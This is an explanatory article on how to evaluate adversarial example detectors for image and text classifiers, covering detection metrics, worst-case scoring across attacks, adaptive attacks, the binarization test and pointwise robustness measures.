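# How to measure adversarial example detectors when test-set accuracy misleads

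## What a detector does and how it is usually scored

An adversarial example detector is a program that flags inputs someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier err. Researchers usually score a detector on a test set that mixes unaltered inputs with attacks made by a known method. A detector can get a nearly perfect score on such a set and still miss attacks made in other ways. Critics of this score propose measuring instead how well the detector does against stronger attacks, how many inputs lie close to an undetected error, or how often the classifier and detector fail as a combined system.

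### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A common small example is recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network turns these numbers, layer by layer, into ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the predicted class. Joosse (2021) trained such a network to compare detectors in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*. It has a single hidden layer of 32 nodes between the pixels and the scores, and it classifies 95.7% of test images correctly.

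A clean input is one that nobody has altered to cause an error. An adversarial example is an input made by slightly altering a clean one so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a network labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. The network mislabels the photograph after each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to see.

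Two distances are commonly used to define how large a "slight" change to an image is. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 784 pixels. Raising every pixel of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 distance of only 1.

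The two distances can therefore rank attacks in opposite orders. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) measured both distances on MNIST. An attack that limits the L-infinity distance produced images with an L-infinity distance of 0.302 and an L2 distance of 5.905 from the originals. An attack that keeps the L2 distance small produced images with distances of 0.656 and 2.866, respectively.

The radius, written ε, is the largest change that still counts as small under the chosen distance. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for a clean image x if the distance between them is at most ε and the classifier assigns x′ to a class other than the true class of x. The definition doesn't fix ε, and researchers choose very different values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an L-infinity radius of 0.25 on MNIST, at which people can still read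 the digits. At that radius, a simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of attacked images and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, allow 3/255, or about 0.012, for photographs. Joosse used a radius of 0.002 in one MNIST test.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every pixel by ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Iterative gradient attacks, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best known, take many smaller steps of this kind and stay within the radius.

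### What a detector reads, and what happens to a flagged input

A detector can take its evidence from the classifier's input, hidden layers or output. Joosse applied the same detector designs separately to the raw pixels, the 32 values in the classifier's hidden layer and its ten output scores. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and trained it to tell original images from attacked ones.

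The *Feature Squeezing* detector runs the classifier on an image and on a simplified copy, with fewer brightness levels or some blur, and compares the two sets of class probabilities. They should nearly agree if the image is clean. If they differ widely, the classifier's answer on the original probably depended on fine detail of the kind an attacker adds.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than thirty detectors and groups them by the data used to fit them. Some are fitted to adversarial examples from one or more attacks, while others use only clean inputs and look for anything that departs from them.

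Many detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. *Feature Squeezing* sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean inputs exceed it. Wan and Yang aim for 0.1%.

When the detector flags an input, the system withholds the classifier's answer. It may then reject the input or turn to a person. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous machine could hand control to a human, and that a face recognition system could ask a person to verify the identity. The detector does not supply the right class, so each flagged input either goes unanswered or takes up someone's time.

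### Which outcomes are failures

The classifier is right or wrong, and the detector flags the input or lets it pass. That gives four cases.

| | Detector lets it pass | Detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | A correct answer goes through | False positive: a correct answer is lost |
| **Classifier wrong** | False negative: a wrong answer goes through | The system stops an error |

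A detector can make two kinds of error: a false positive, which is a false alarm, and a false negative, which is a missed attack. How serious each error is depends on the use. Joosse notes that a security-critical system may tolerate some false alarms but no missed attacks.

This table, which follows Joosse's definitions, sorts inputs by whether the classifier gets them right, while a test set sorts them by whether they are clean or adversarial. The two sortings disagree about clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which make up 4.3% of the test images for Joosse's network and 8.7% for the one Metzen and colleagues used. For example, if the network classifies a sloppy handwritten 4 as a 9 and the detector flags it, sorting by origin makes this a false alarm, even though the detector has stopped an error.

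Papers differ on whether flagging a misclassified clean image is a mistake. Aldahdooh and colleagues divide the number of flagged clean inputs by the total number of clean inputs, so flagging the sloppy 4 counts against the detector. *AdvCheck* (2023) counts such a flag as a success, and reports detection rates of up to 97% on naturally misclassified images, against about 70% for earlier detectors. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) also treats natural and adversarial errors as one target. Joosse leaves misclassified clean images out of the test set, so the question doesn't arise.

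The opposite mismatch is an attacked input that the classifier still gets right. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that this is common among classifiers trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, such classifiers get more than half of the attacked inputs right. A detector that rejected every attacked input would discard those correct answers, so Pang and colleagues conclude that rejection should depend on whether the classifier is wrong. *GAT* (2019) instead counts any rejected attack as properly handled, whatever the classifier's answer. *Feature Squeezing* also does not count alarms on failed attacks as false positives, on the ground that they give early warning of an attacker.

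False positive rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable. The term "true positive" can also mislead, because Pang and colleagues use it for a correctly classified input that the system accepts, while most of the detection literature uses it for an adversarial example that the detector flags.

### How researchers build a test set

Joosse's procedure is typical. It starts from the 10,000 MNIST test images, with a little random noise added so that a detector cannot identify attacks just by checking whether the background is pure black. FGSM with a radius of 0.1 then produces an attacked copy of each image. A pair stays in the set only if the classifier gets the original right and the attacked copy wrong. The classifier was right on roughly 9,570 originals, and the attack succeeded on 9,540 of them. These 9,540 originals and their attacked copies make a set of 19,080 inputs, half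 clean and half adversarial.

Other papers vary these steps. In their first experiments, Metzen and colleagues kept every test image and its attacked copy, whether or not the attack succeeded, so some inputs labelled adversarial came from failed attacks. *Feature Squeezing* used up to eleven attacks, ran each on the same 100 correctly classified images per dataset, and added an equal number of clean images. Wan and Yang compared 3,066 successful PGD attacks with 100,000 clean images. Measuring a false positive rate near 0.1% requires a large clean sample, because a thousand clean images would yield only about one false alarm.

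### Accuracy, TPR, FPR and the ROC curve

A confusion matrix counts how many images the detector flagged and how many it did not in each half of the test set. The one below is for Joosse's simplest detector, a linear support vector machine, which flags an image when a weighted sum of its pixel values exceeds a threshold.

| | Adversarial | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8,408 | 917 |
| **Passed** | 1,132 | 8,623 |

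Three figures follow from it:

- The true positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags: 8,408 / 9,540 = 0.881.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags: 917 / 9,540 = 0.096.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (8,408 + 8,623) / 19,080 = 0.893.

Accuracy depends on the mix of inputs, and in most systems nearly all inputs are clean. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, this detector would flag about 880 adversarial examples and about 96,000 clean inputs out of a million. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, yet its accuracy would be 0.904. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.999. For this reason, *Feature Squeezing* fixes the FPR first and then reports the TPR.

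Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

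A detector might score three adversarial examples 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean inputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the adversarial examples and flags no clean inputs. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but flags one clean input. Pairing each adversarial example with each clean input gives nine pairs. The adversarial example has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

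Published values are often much higher. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports an AUC of about 0.997 or more against three attacks on every dataset it used.

The AUC covers every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so Wan and Yang also report the area for false positive rates up to 0.1% alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends an ROC curve to show how much accuracy on clean data a system loses as it rejects more inputs. Recent papers tend to report several measures. For example, the metrics in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) include accuracy, TPR, precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial) and AUC.

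### The score depends on the attacks in the set

Of the quantities above, only the FPR is independent of the attack, as long as the clean images stay the same. The TPR, accuracy and AUC all depend on which adversarial examples someone chose to generate.

A detector's score can vary widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination in *Feature Squeezing* caught 84.5% of successful attacks overall. It caught every example from some attacks but only 20.8% of those from FGSM, so a test set with more FGSM examples would have given the same detector a lower overall figure. Wan and Yang tested an earlier detector, TTP, which measures how the classifier's response shifts when the image gets extra padding. At one fixed threshold, TTP flagged 95.56% of the examples from a 40-step PGD attack and 59.08% of those from APGD-DLR, a PGD variant with a different objective. A detector in *Mechanistic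 Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has an AUC of 0.982 on PGD and 0.880 on FGSM.

A detector's score also depends on which attack it was trained on. Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others, using photographs from ten classes. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 0.5. The detector trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 0.89 on new FGSM examples and 0.61 on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes.

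Transfer is sometimes much better than that. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate detector for each of the five attack families in its standard test, and the one trained on PGD still does well on the other four. Wan and Yang also trained their detector, VoteAlign, on PGD examples, and it flagged at least 99.48% of the successful examples from each of five attacks.

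Such results are good evidence about attacks similar to those in the test. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors transferred best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. All five attacks in Wan and Yang's comparison try to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Joosse's most accurate detector scored 0.9999 on FGSM examples but missed other adversarial examples that were very close to clean images. An attacker can choose a method after the detector is in place, and that method may not have been in any test set.

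## First view: score detectors on better-chosen and stronger attacks

A test set can contain the wrong attacks, and one remedy is to choose better ones. Researchers who take this view still generate adversarial examples and count how many the detector flags, but they change which attacks they include, where they set the detection threshold and what they count as catching an attack.

### The case for measuring with attacks

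Running attacks takes little computing power. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) re-tested four published detectors on a single graphics processor (GPU). Its attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also used one GPU and produced 2,700 results. It tested five versions of a detector on three datasets with four attacks, and varied the classifier and the amount of training data.

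Attacks also work on large models. A gradient attack needs the same kind of computation as training, so anyone who could train a classifier can also attack it. Some attacks need only the classifier's outputs, so they work even on a model that the tester can reach only through a web service.

The results are easy to compare. If two detectors are tested on the same attacked images at the same false positive rate, the one that flags more of them did better on that test. A successful attack is also hard to dispute, because anyone can rerun the classifier and detector on the image it produced and check that the classifier gets it wrong and the detector doesn't flag it.

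A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Some of the proposals below address that problem, while others concern how to count successful attacks.

### Reporting the detection rate at a low false positive rate

The simplest fix is to keep the same attacks but replace accuracy and AUC with the TPR at one fixed, low FPR, as *Feature Squeezing* does. The rarer attacks are, the lower that FPR has to be.

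Suppose a detector flags 95% of adversarial examples and 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the clean inputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, so a person reviewing every alarm would look at about 106 inputs for each attack found.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

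p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

When p is small, the share of alarms that are real is roughly p × TPR / FPR, so the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of TPR. Raising the TPR in the example from 95% to 100% lifts that share from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean input in 10,500.

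The share p depends on the system and its attackers, and it can change quickly. A website that nobody has attacked may suddenly receive thousands of attempts from one person. Researchers can't know p in advance, but they can report the TPR at a stated FPR, and operators can then combine those rates with their own estimate of p.

The AUC can't replace this figure. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, represent each run of a classifier as a graph of its active units and the connections between them, and train a second network to tell clean graphs from adversarial ones. They report both measures on CIFAR-10:

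| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9945 | 91.0% |
| PGD | 0.9956 | 90.5% |
| APGD-DLR | 0.9968 | 89.0% |

The AUC rises down the table while the TPR falls. Both differences are tiny, and with 200 adversarial images in each test, one percentage point of TPR is only two images. But the AUC, which is above 0.99 in every row, doesn't show that the detector misses about one attack in ten at this threshold.

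The size of the clean sample limits the precision of such a figure. Ben Hmida and Khan used 200 clean images per attack, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone changes the expected share of real alarms by a factor of roughly thirty. The measure can also fail when a detector separates clean and adversarial inputs perfectly. Their detector did so on two sets of malware data, yet its TPR at 1% FPR came out as 0, which they attributed to a degenerate ROC curve.

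Larger clean samples would solve most of this, and they cost little because nobody has to attack them.

### Requiring the detector to catch every attack on an image

Evaluating a detector at a low false positive rate doesn't address the choice of attack. Most papers that use several attacks report one figure for each, or an average. But an attacker can try several attacks on the same image and use whichever succeeds.

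Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, build this into the score. They start from a clean image x and run a whole group of attacks on it, all with the same distance and the same radius. They discard every attacked copy that the classifier still gets right. The remaining copies are the successful attacks on x, and the rule is as follows:

- The image counts as a true positive if the detector flags every successful attack on it.
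- The image counts as a false negative if the detector lets at least one of them pass.
- Clean images count as before: a flagged one is a false positive and an unflagged one is a true negative.

Worst-case TPR can be much lower than the TPR on each attack. Suppose four attacks all succeed on every image, and the detector flags 90% of the examples from each. If it misses the same images every time, its worst-case TPR is still 90%. If the misses never overlap, it is 60%. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The four separate TPRs are the same in all three cases, so an operator can't tell from them which case applies.

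The attacks in a group differ partly in their objective, the quantity the attack is designed to increase. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which measures the classifier's error on the true class. Granese and colleagues add three others. Two, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, measure how far the class probabilities have moved from those on the clean image. The third, Gini impurity, is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes.

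They first show why this matters with a small artificial example. They drew 300 points from each of two round, overlapping clouds in the plane, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and trained a small network to tell the clouds apart. Attacks with the cross-entropy objective moved points well into the other class's region, while attacks with Gini impurity left them where the classifier was least certain. They then trained a simple detector on one kind of attack and tested it on both.

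| Detector trained on | Accuracy on the same objective | Accuracy on the other objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attacks | 71% | 62% |
| Gini impurity attacks | 87% | 63% |

Training on both kinds of attack gave 66.3% on cross-entropy attacks and 79.8% on Gini attacks. These results are more balanced, but each is lower than the specialized detector's result on its own objective. The example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. The Gini attacks had a radius of 5, while the centres of the clouds are only 2.8 apart, so the changes were not small. Because of a related concern about where attacks leave their images, other researchers have built test sets from far-boundary adversarial examples, which are discussed in a later section.

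The same thing happens with real detectors. Granese and colleagues tested *Feature Squeezing* and LID, a detector that examines how points cluster around an input in the classifier's hidden layers. They used attacks that limit the L1 distance, the total size of the changes across all pixels. On CIFAR-10, *Feature Squeezing* had an average AUC of 0.928 against cross-entropy attacks, compared with 0.696 for LID. Against Gini attacks, *Feature Squeezing* fell to 0.735 and LID rose to 0.889. Testing with only one objective could have put either detector well ahead of the other.

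The full comparison covers five detectors. The researchers trained NSS, KD-BU and LID on PGD examples with a small L-infinity radius, and fitted Feature Squeezing and MagNet to clean images alone. The table gives their scores under the worst-case rule, averaged over the groups of attacks. The FPR columns show the share of clean images each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked images.

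| Detector | AUC, MNIST | FPR at 95% TPR, MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.907 | 29.3% | 0.718 | 66.1% |
| KD-BU | 0.515 | 93.9% | 0.530 | 95.2% |
| LID | 0.854 | 41.1% | 0.640 | 81.8% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | 0.728 | 71.3% | 0.664 | 73.6% |
| MagNet | 0.934 | 29.8% | 0.646 | 69.7% |

No detector in the table is usable at that threshold. Even the best detector on CIFAR-10 would reject two thirds of clean images. Detectors trained on PGD examples did no better as a group than those trained without them.

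The worst-case rule accounts for only part of the drop. The three trained detectors learned from one attack at one radius and were then tested on many, whereas the original papers often used a detector trained separately for each attack. KD-BU scored close to guessing even in several tests with a single objective.

Under this rule, the score tends to fall as the group of attacks grows. For most L-infinity radii the group has twelve or thirteen attacked copies per image, against four in the L1 group, so a lower L-infinity score doesn't show that each L-infinity attack is harder to detect. The worst-case score can also be higher than the score for a single objective. For example, if the cross-entropy attack fails on an image, that image drops out of the cross-entropy test but stays in the worst-case test if another attack succeeds. It then counts in the detector's favour if the detector flags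 every successful attack.

Detection also depends on the size of the change. NSS, which looks for departures from the usual statistics of natural images, had an AUC of 0.495 against PGD attacks with an L2 radius of 0.125 and 0.968 against those with a radius of 2. A larger radius makes attacks easier to detect, even though it makes the images harder to classify correctly.

### Aiming the attack at the detector

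All the attackers in *MEAD* try to fool only the classifier, which Granese and colleagues name as a limit of their work. Adding more attacks of this kind still wouldn't test a detector against an attacker who knows it is there. An adaptive attack does this by using knowledge of the detector to look for an image that fools the classifier and also gets past the detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector. This is demanding, but it separates the quality of the detector from the secrecy around it. A detector that works only while its design is secret stops protecting the classifier once the design leaks or an attacker guesses it.

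They score the result with SR@N, the attack success rate at a false positive rate of N%. The tester sets the detector's threshold so that it flags N% of clean inputs, then runs targeted attacks, each meant to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. SR@N is the share of these attacks where the classifier chooses the target class and the detector doesn't flag the image.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks at a 5% FPR. The classifier gives the target class on 970 of the images, and the detector flags 40 of those. The other 930 attacks succeed, so SR@5 is 93%. In a second test, the classifier gives the target class on only 100 of 1,000 images, and the detector flags four of them, so SR@5 is 9.6%. The TPR is nearly the same in both tests, about 4%, even though the first system nearly always fails and the second usually resists the attack. SR@N shows the difference because its denominator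 includes the attacks that didn't fool the classifier.

Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack success rate at false positive rates of 5% (SR@5) and 50% (SR@50). Many earlier papers use 5%, while 50% is an extreme setting at which the system would reject half of its clean inputs. An operator who runs at 1% or less because attacks are rare would flag fewer inputs, so the same attacked images would succeed at least as often as they do at 5%. Using targeted attacks also favours the defender, because the researchers estimate that causing any error is about ten times easier than causing a chosen one.

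Two re-evaluations made this kind of testing standard advice. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods, a result that Vashagh and Razavi-Far still cite as a reason to aim attacks at the detector. In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four classifiers with newer detectors, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% and each detector's AUC to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

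### Why a failed attack proves nothing

These re-evaluations were informative because the attacks succeeded. When an adaptive attack fails, either no undetected adversarial example exists within the radius or the attack didn't find one, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

An attack cannot try every allowed change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images around a single photograph. An attack with a hundred steps tests about a hundred of them. Gradients usually guide the search in a useful direction, but it can fail if the defence disturbs the gradients, which some defences do, often without their designers intending it. A badly chosen step size can also make the search fail.

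Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who finds an error in a proof has good reason to stop believing it, and doesn't need to show that the theorem is false. They argue that critics should likewise be able to reject a defence's evaluation without breaking the defence. At present a critic usually has to produce working adversarial examples, even if the original evaluation was plainly too weak to support the claim.

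Some existing checks look for signs that an attack is broken. For instance, an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image must be faulty, since an unlimited attacker could replace the image with one from another class. These checks catch only some weak attacks.

### Testing the attack with a planted error

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct check, the binarization test. They alter the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each clean image, the usual procedure is as follows:

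1. Draw 999 random points from inside the allowed region around the image, and one point from a corner of that region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε. Leave a small gap between the inner points and the edge.
2. Run these points and the clean image through all layers of the classifier except the last, and record the resulting values.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The clean image and the inner points belong to one class and the corner point belongs to the other. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
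4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from the clean image, and record whether it finds a point of the second class within the radius.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has missed one that exists. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The researchers used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95. Only the last layer of the network changes, so most of the original network's obstacles to an attack remain.

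The test must also be hard enough to distinguish a strong attack from random search. If the new layer assigns a large part of the region to the second class, almost any search will succeed. The researchers therefore run a random search alongside the attack and compare the two success rates. If random search does about as well as the attack, the score is not evidence that the attack is strong. They can make the test harder by drawing more inner points or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the corner point. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version, it fails the test.

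When a defense includes a detector, the planted example must also evade it. In the regular version of the test, the researchers redraw the corner point until the detector doesn't flag it. The attack then has to find an unflagged point that belongs to the second class.

An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version of the test, because the detector was built for the original classifier and may flag almost nothing near the planted example. The researchers therefore add an inverted test, in which they choose a corner point that the detector flags and reverse the detector's verdicts. The attack then has to find a point of the second class that the original detector would flag. An attack that ignores the detector may do well on one version by luck but is unlikely to do well on both, so the researchers require a pass on each and use the lower score.

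They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, ten without a detector and three with one. Stronger attacks had broken, or later broke, all thirteen. The test would have exposed eleven of the evaluations as too weak, including all three with detectors. One detector, which examines how much each part of the input contributes to the classifier's answer, had a reported robust accuracy (the share of images on which the defence holds under attack) of 99%. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it had targeted only the classifier. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

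Two weak evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the error. The test can't detect this mistake because its two-class network always classifies the clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder with the settings they tried.

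Four of the stronger attacks also scored below the 0.95 needed to pass, even though they had broken the defences. An attack that fails the test probably overstates how robust the defence is, but it may still do serious damage. A pass shows that the attack can find one planted error. If the attack then fails to break the defence, that is better evidence of robustness than a failed attack alone, but it isn't proof, because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

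The test needs adapting to each defence. It suits classifiers whose last layer is linear, which includes most standard networks. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of unusual defences to write their own versions. Their whole study took about 2,500 GPU hours, compared with a few minutes for one attack, but many research groups could manage that.

### What detector papers measured in 2026

Four papers from 2026, *NeuroTrace*, *GraphRectify*, *RTD-Guard* and *AEGIS*, show how far these proposals have reached everyday practice. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects texts in which an attacker has swapped words to mislead a classifier. It hides the five words that look most out of place and measures how far the classifier's confidence moves. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) checks whether a classifier's answers stay stable when an image is flipped, blurred or partly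 covered. It covers attacks that go beyond small pixel changes and use stickers, rotations or changes of texture.

| Paper | TPR at a fixed FPR | Other main measures | Attacks aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | At 10% FPR | AUC, F1 | None |
| Ben Hmida and Khan | At 1% FPR | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, AUC | None |
| Boughdiri and colleagues | Not reported | Accuracy, F1, AUC, calibration | None |
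| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Not reported | AUC, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Four |

F1 combines precision and the TPR into one number, and calibration measures whether a program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. No paper in the table combines a low fixed FPR with attacks aimed at the detector. None uses the worst-case rule from *MEAD* or checks its attacks with a planted error.

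Both fixed FPRs are higher than an operator would need. At a 10% FPR, Zhu and colleagues report TPRs between 96.3% and 100% across twelve combinations of dataset and attack. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, even a perfect TPR at that FPR would mean that only one alarm in a thousand was real. Ben Hmida and Khan chose a stricter 1%, but their attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, about ten times the 8/255 that Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed. They describe this as a stress test, but it probably made the detector's task easier, because *MEAD* found large changes much easier to detect.

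Boughdiri and colleagues test attacks absent from training. Their detector's AUC was 0.865 on a mixture of PGD with rotation and scaling, and between 0.882 and 0.912 on images made to fool a different network. These tests measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, but not how well it handles an attacker who searches for its weaknesses. The test set also has 50,000 adversarial images and only 10,000 clean ones, whereas clean images usually far outnumber adversarial ones in ordinary use, so measures that depend on precision won't carry over. Ben Hmida and Khan say they tested no adaptive attacks and call them a crucial next step.

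*GraphRectify* is the exception. It studies how to reuse a detector after the classifier behind it has changed, and all four of its test attacks are designed to fool the new classifier and the detector together. The average AUC was 0.877 and the accuracy 0.708. If half of the test inputs were clean, that accuracy means the TPR exceeded the FPR by only 42 percentage points at the chosen threshold. These scores are much lower than in the other three papers, but the datasets and radii differ too much to say how far the adaptive attacks explain the gap.

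There is also reason to suspect that stronger attacks would lower these scores further. A longer search should usually find images at least as good for the attacker, but the detector's AUC was higher against a 100-step attack (0.912) than against a one-step attack with the same radius (0.836). The attacks balance two aims and the AUC reflects only one of them, which may explain the ordering without any flaw in the longer attack. A planted-error test could help settle this. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

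A shared benchmark would make such results easier to compare. Researchers have a standard public test, RobustBench, for classifiers trained to resist attacks. Granese and colleagues knew of no equivalent for detectors in 2022, and the three image papers from 2026 each built their own test sets. For text, Zhu and colleagues used a 2022 benchmark with three collections of news stories and reviews, four word-swapping attacks and a fixed classifier, and compared their detector with six earlier ones on the same examples. But the attacked texts in that benchmark are older than the new detector, so none of them could have been written to evade it. To include adaptive attacks, a shared benchmark would have to specify how to attack each new detector rather than supply only a fixed set of examples.

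## Second view: count the inputs that lie close to an undetected error

Any score based on attacks may fall when someone invents a better attack. The tester can instead ask, for each clean input, whether any change within the radius would cause a classification error that the detector misses. The answer depends only on the classifier, the detector, the input and the radius, not on the attack used to search for such a change.

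### How much a score can depend on the attack

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) counted how many MNIST test images had an adversarial example within an L-infinity radius of 20 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.08. They tested LeNet, a small image classifier with 99.08% accuracy, and the count varied widely with the attack. FGSM found an adversarial example for one image in 10,000. An earlier attack, which uses numerical optimization, found one for 1.32% of images, and their own method, which solves a linear program, found one for 7.15%.

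They then trained LeNet further on adversarial examples made with either the optimization attack or the linear program, and counted again with both methods.

| Extra training | Images with an adversarial example, by optimization attack | By linear program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Two rounds on examples from the optimization attack | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Two rounds on examples from the linear program | 1.12% | 5.03% |

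Training on the optimization attack's examples cut the number of inputs close to an error by a quarter, the best result of any method, when the same attack was used to find those errors. The count barely fell when the linear program was used instead. The network had learned to resist one attack, and a researcher who tested it with only that attack would have thought it more robust than it was.

LeNet had no detector, but detectors have the same weakness, even when the type of attack is familiar. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes detectors that were trained on attacks with one radius and missed attacks with a smaller one.

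### The distance to the nearest error

To get away from particular attacks, Bastani and colleagues start from a distance. They call a classifier f robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if f gives every point within ε of x the same class as x. The pointwise robustness of f at x is the smallest radius at which this fails:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x for radius ε }

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, so if the classifier's answer changes just beyond a certain distance but not at that distance, the pointwise robustness is still that distance.

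Two further measures summarize these distances over all the inputs that the classifier may receive. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness of those inputs alone:

μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

In practice, researchers estimate both from a test set, by counting the inputs with ρ ≤ ε and averaging their distances.

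Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier is right up to and including 1 and wrong above it. The clean inputs 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 then have a pointwise robustness of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Two of the four lie within a radius of 0.2 of an error, so the adversarial frequency at that radius is 0.5. The adversarial severity is the average robustness of those two inputs, 0.1 and 0.05, which is 0.075. A smaller severity is worse, despite the name, because an attacker needs a smaller change.

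Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, which they use to compare networks with similar frequencies. For example, a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 brightness steps. Extra training on adversarial examples reduced the frequency only to 59.6% but raised the severity to 3.88, so the remaining errors were on average more than a third further from the inputs.

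Severity can also get worse while a network improves. On LeNet, training on the linear program's own examples reduced its count from 7.15% to 5.03%, but severity worsened from 12.4 to 11.7. Training probably fixed the images whose nearest errors were already far away, which removed them from the average and left the images with closer errors.

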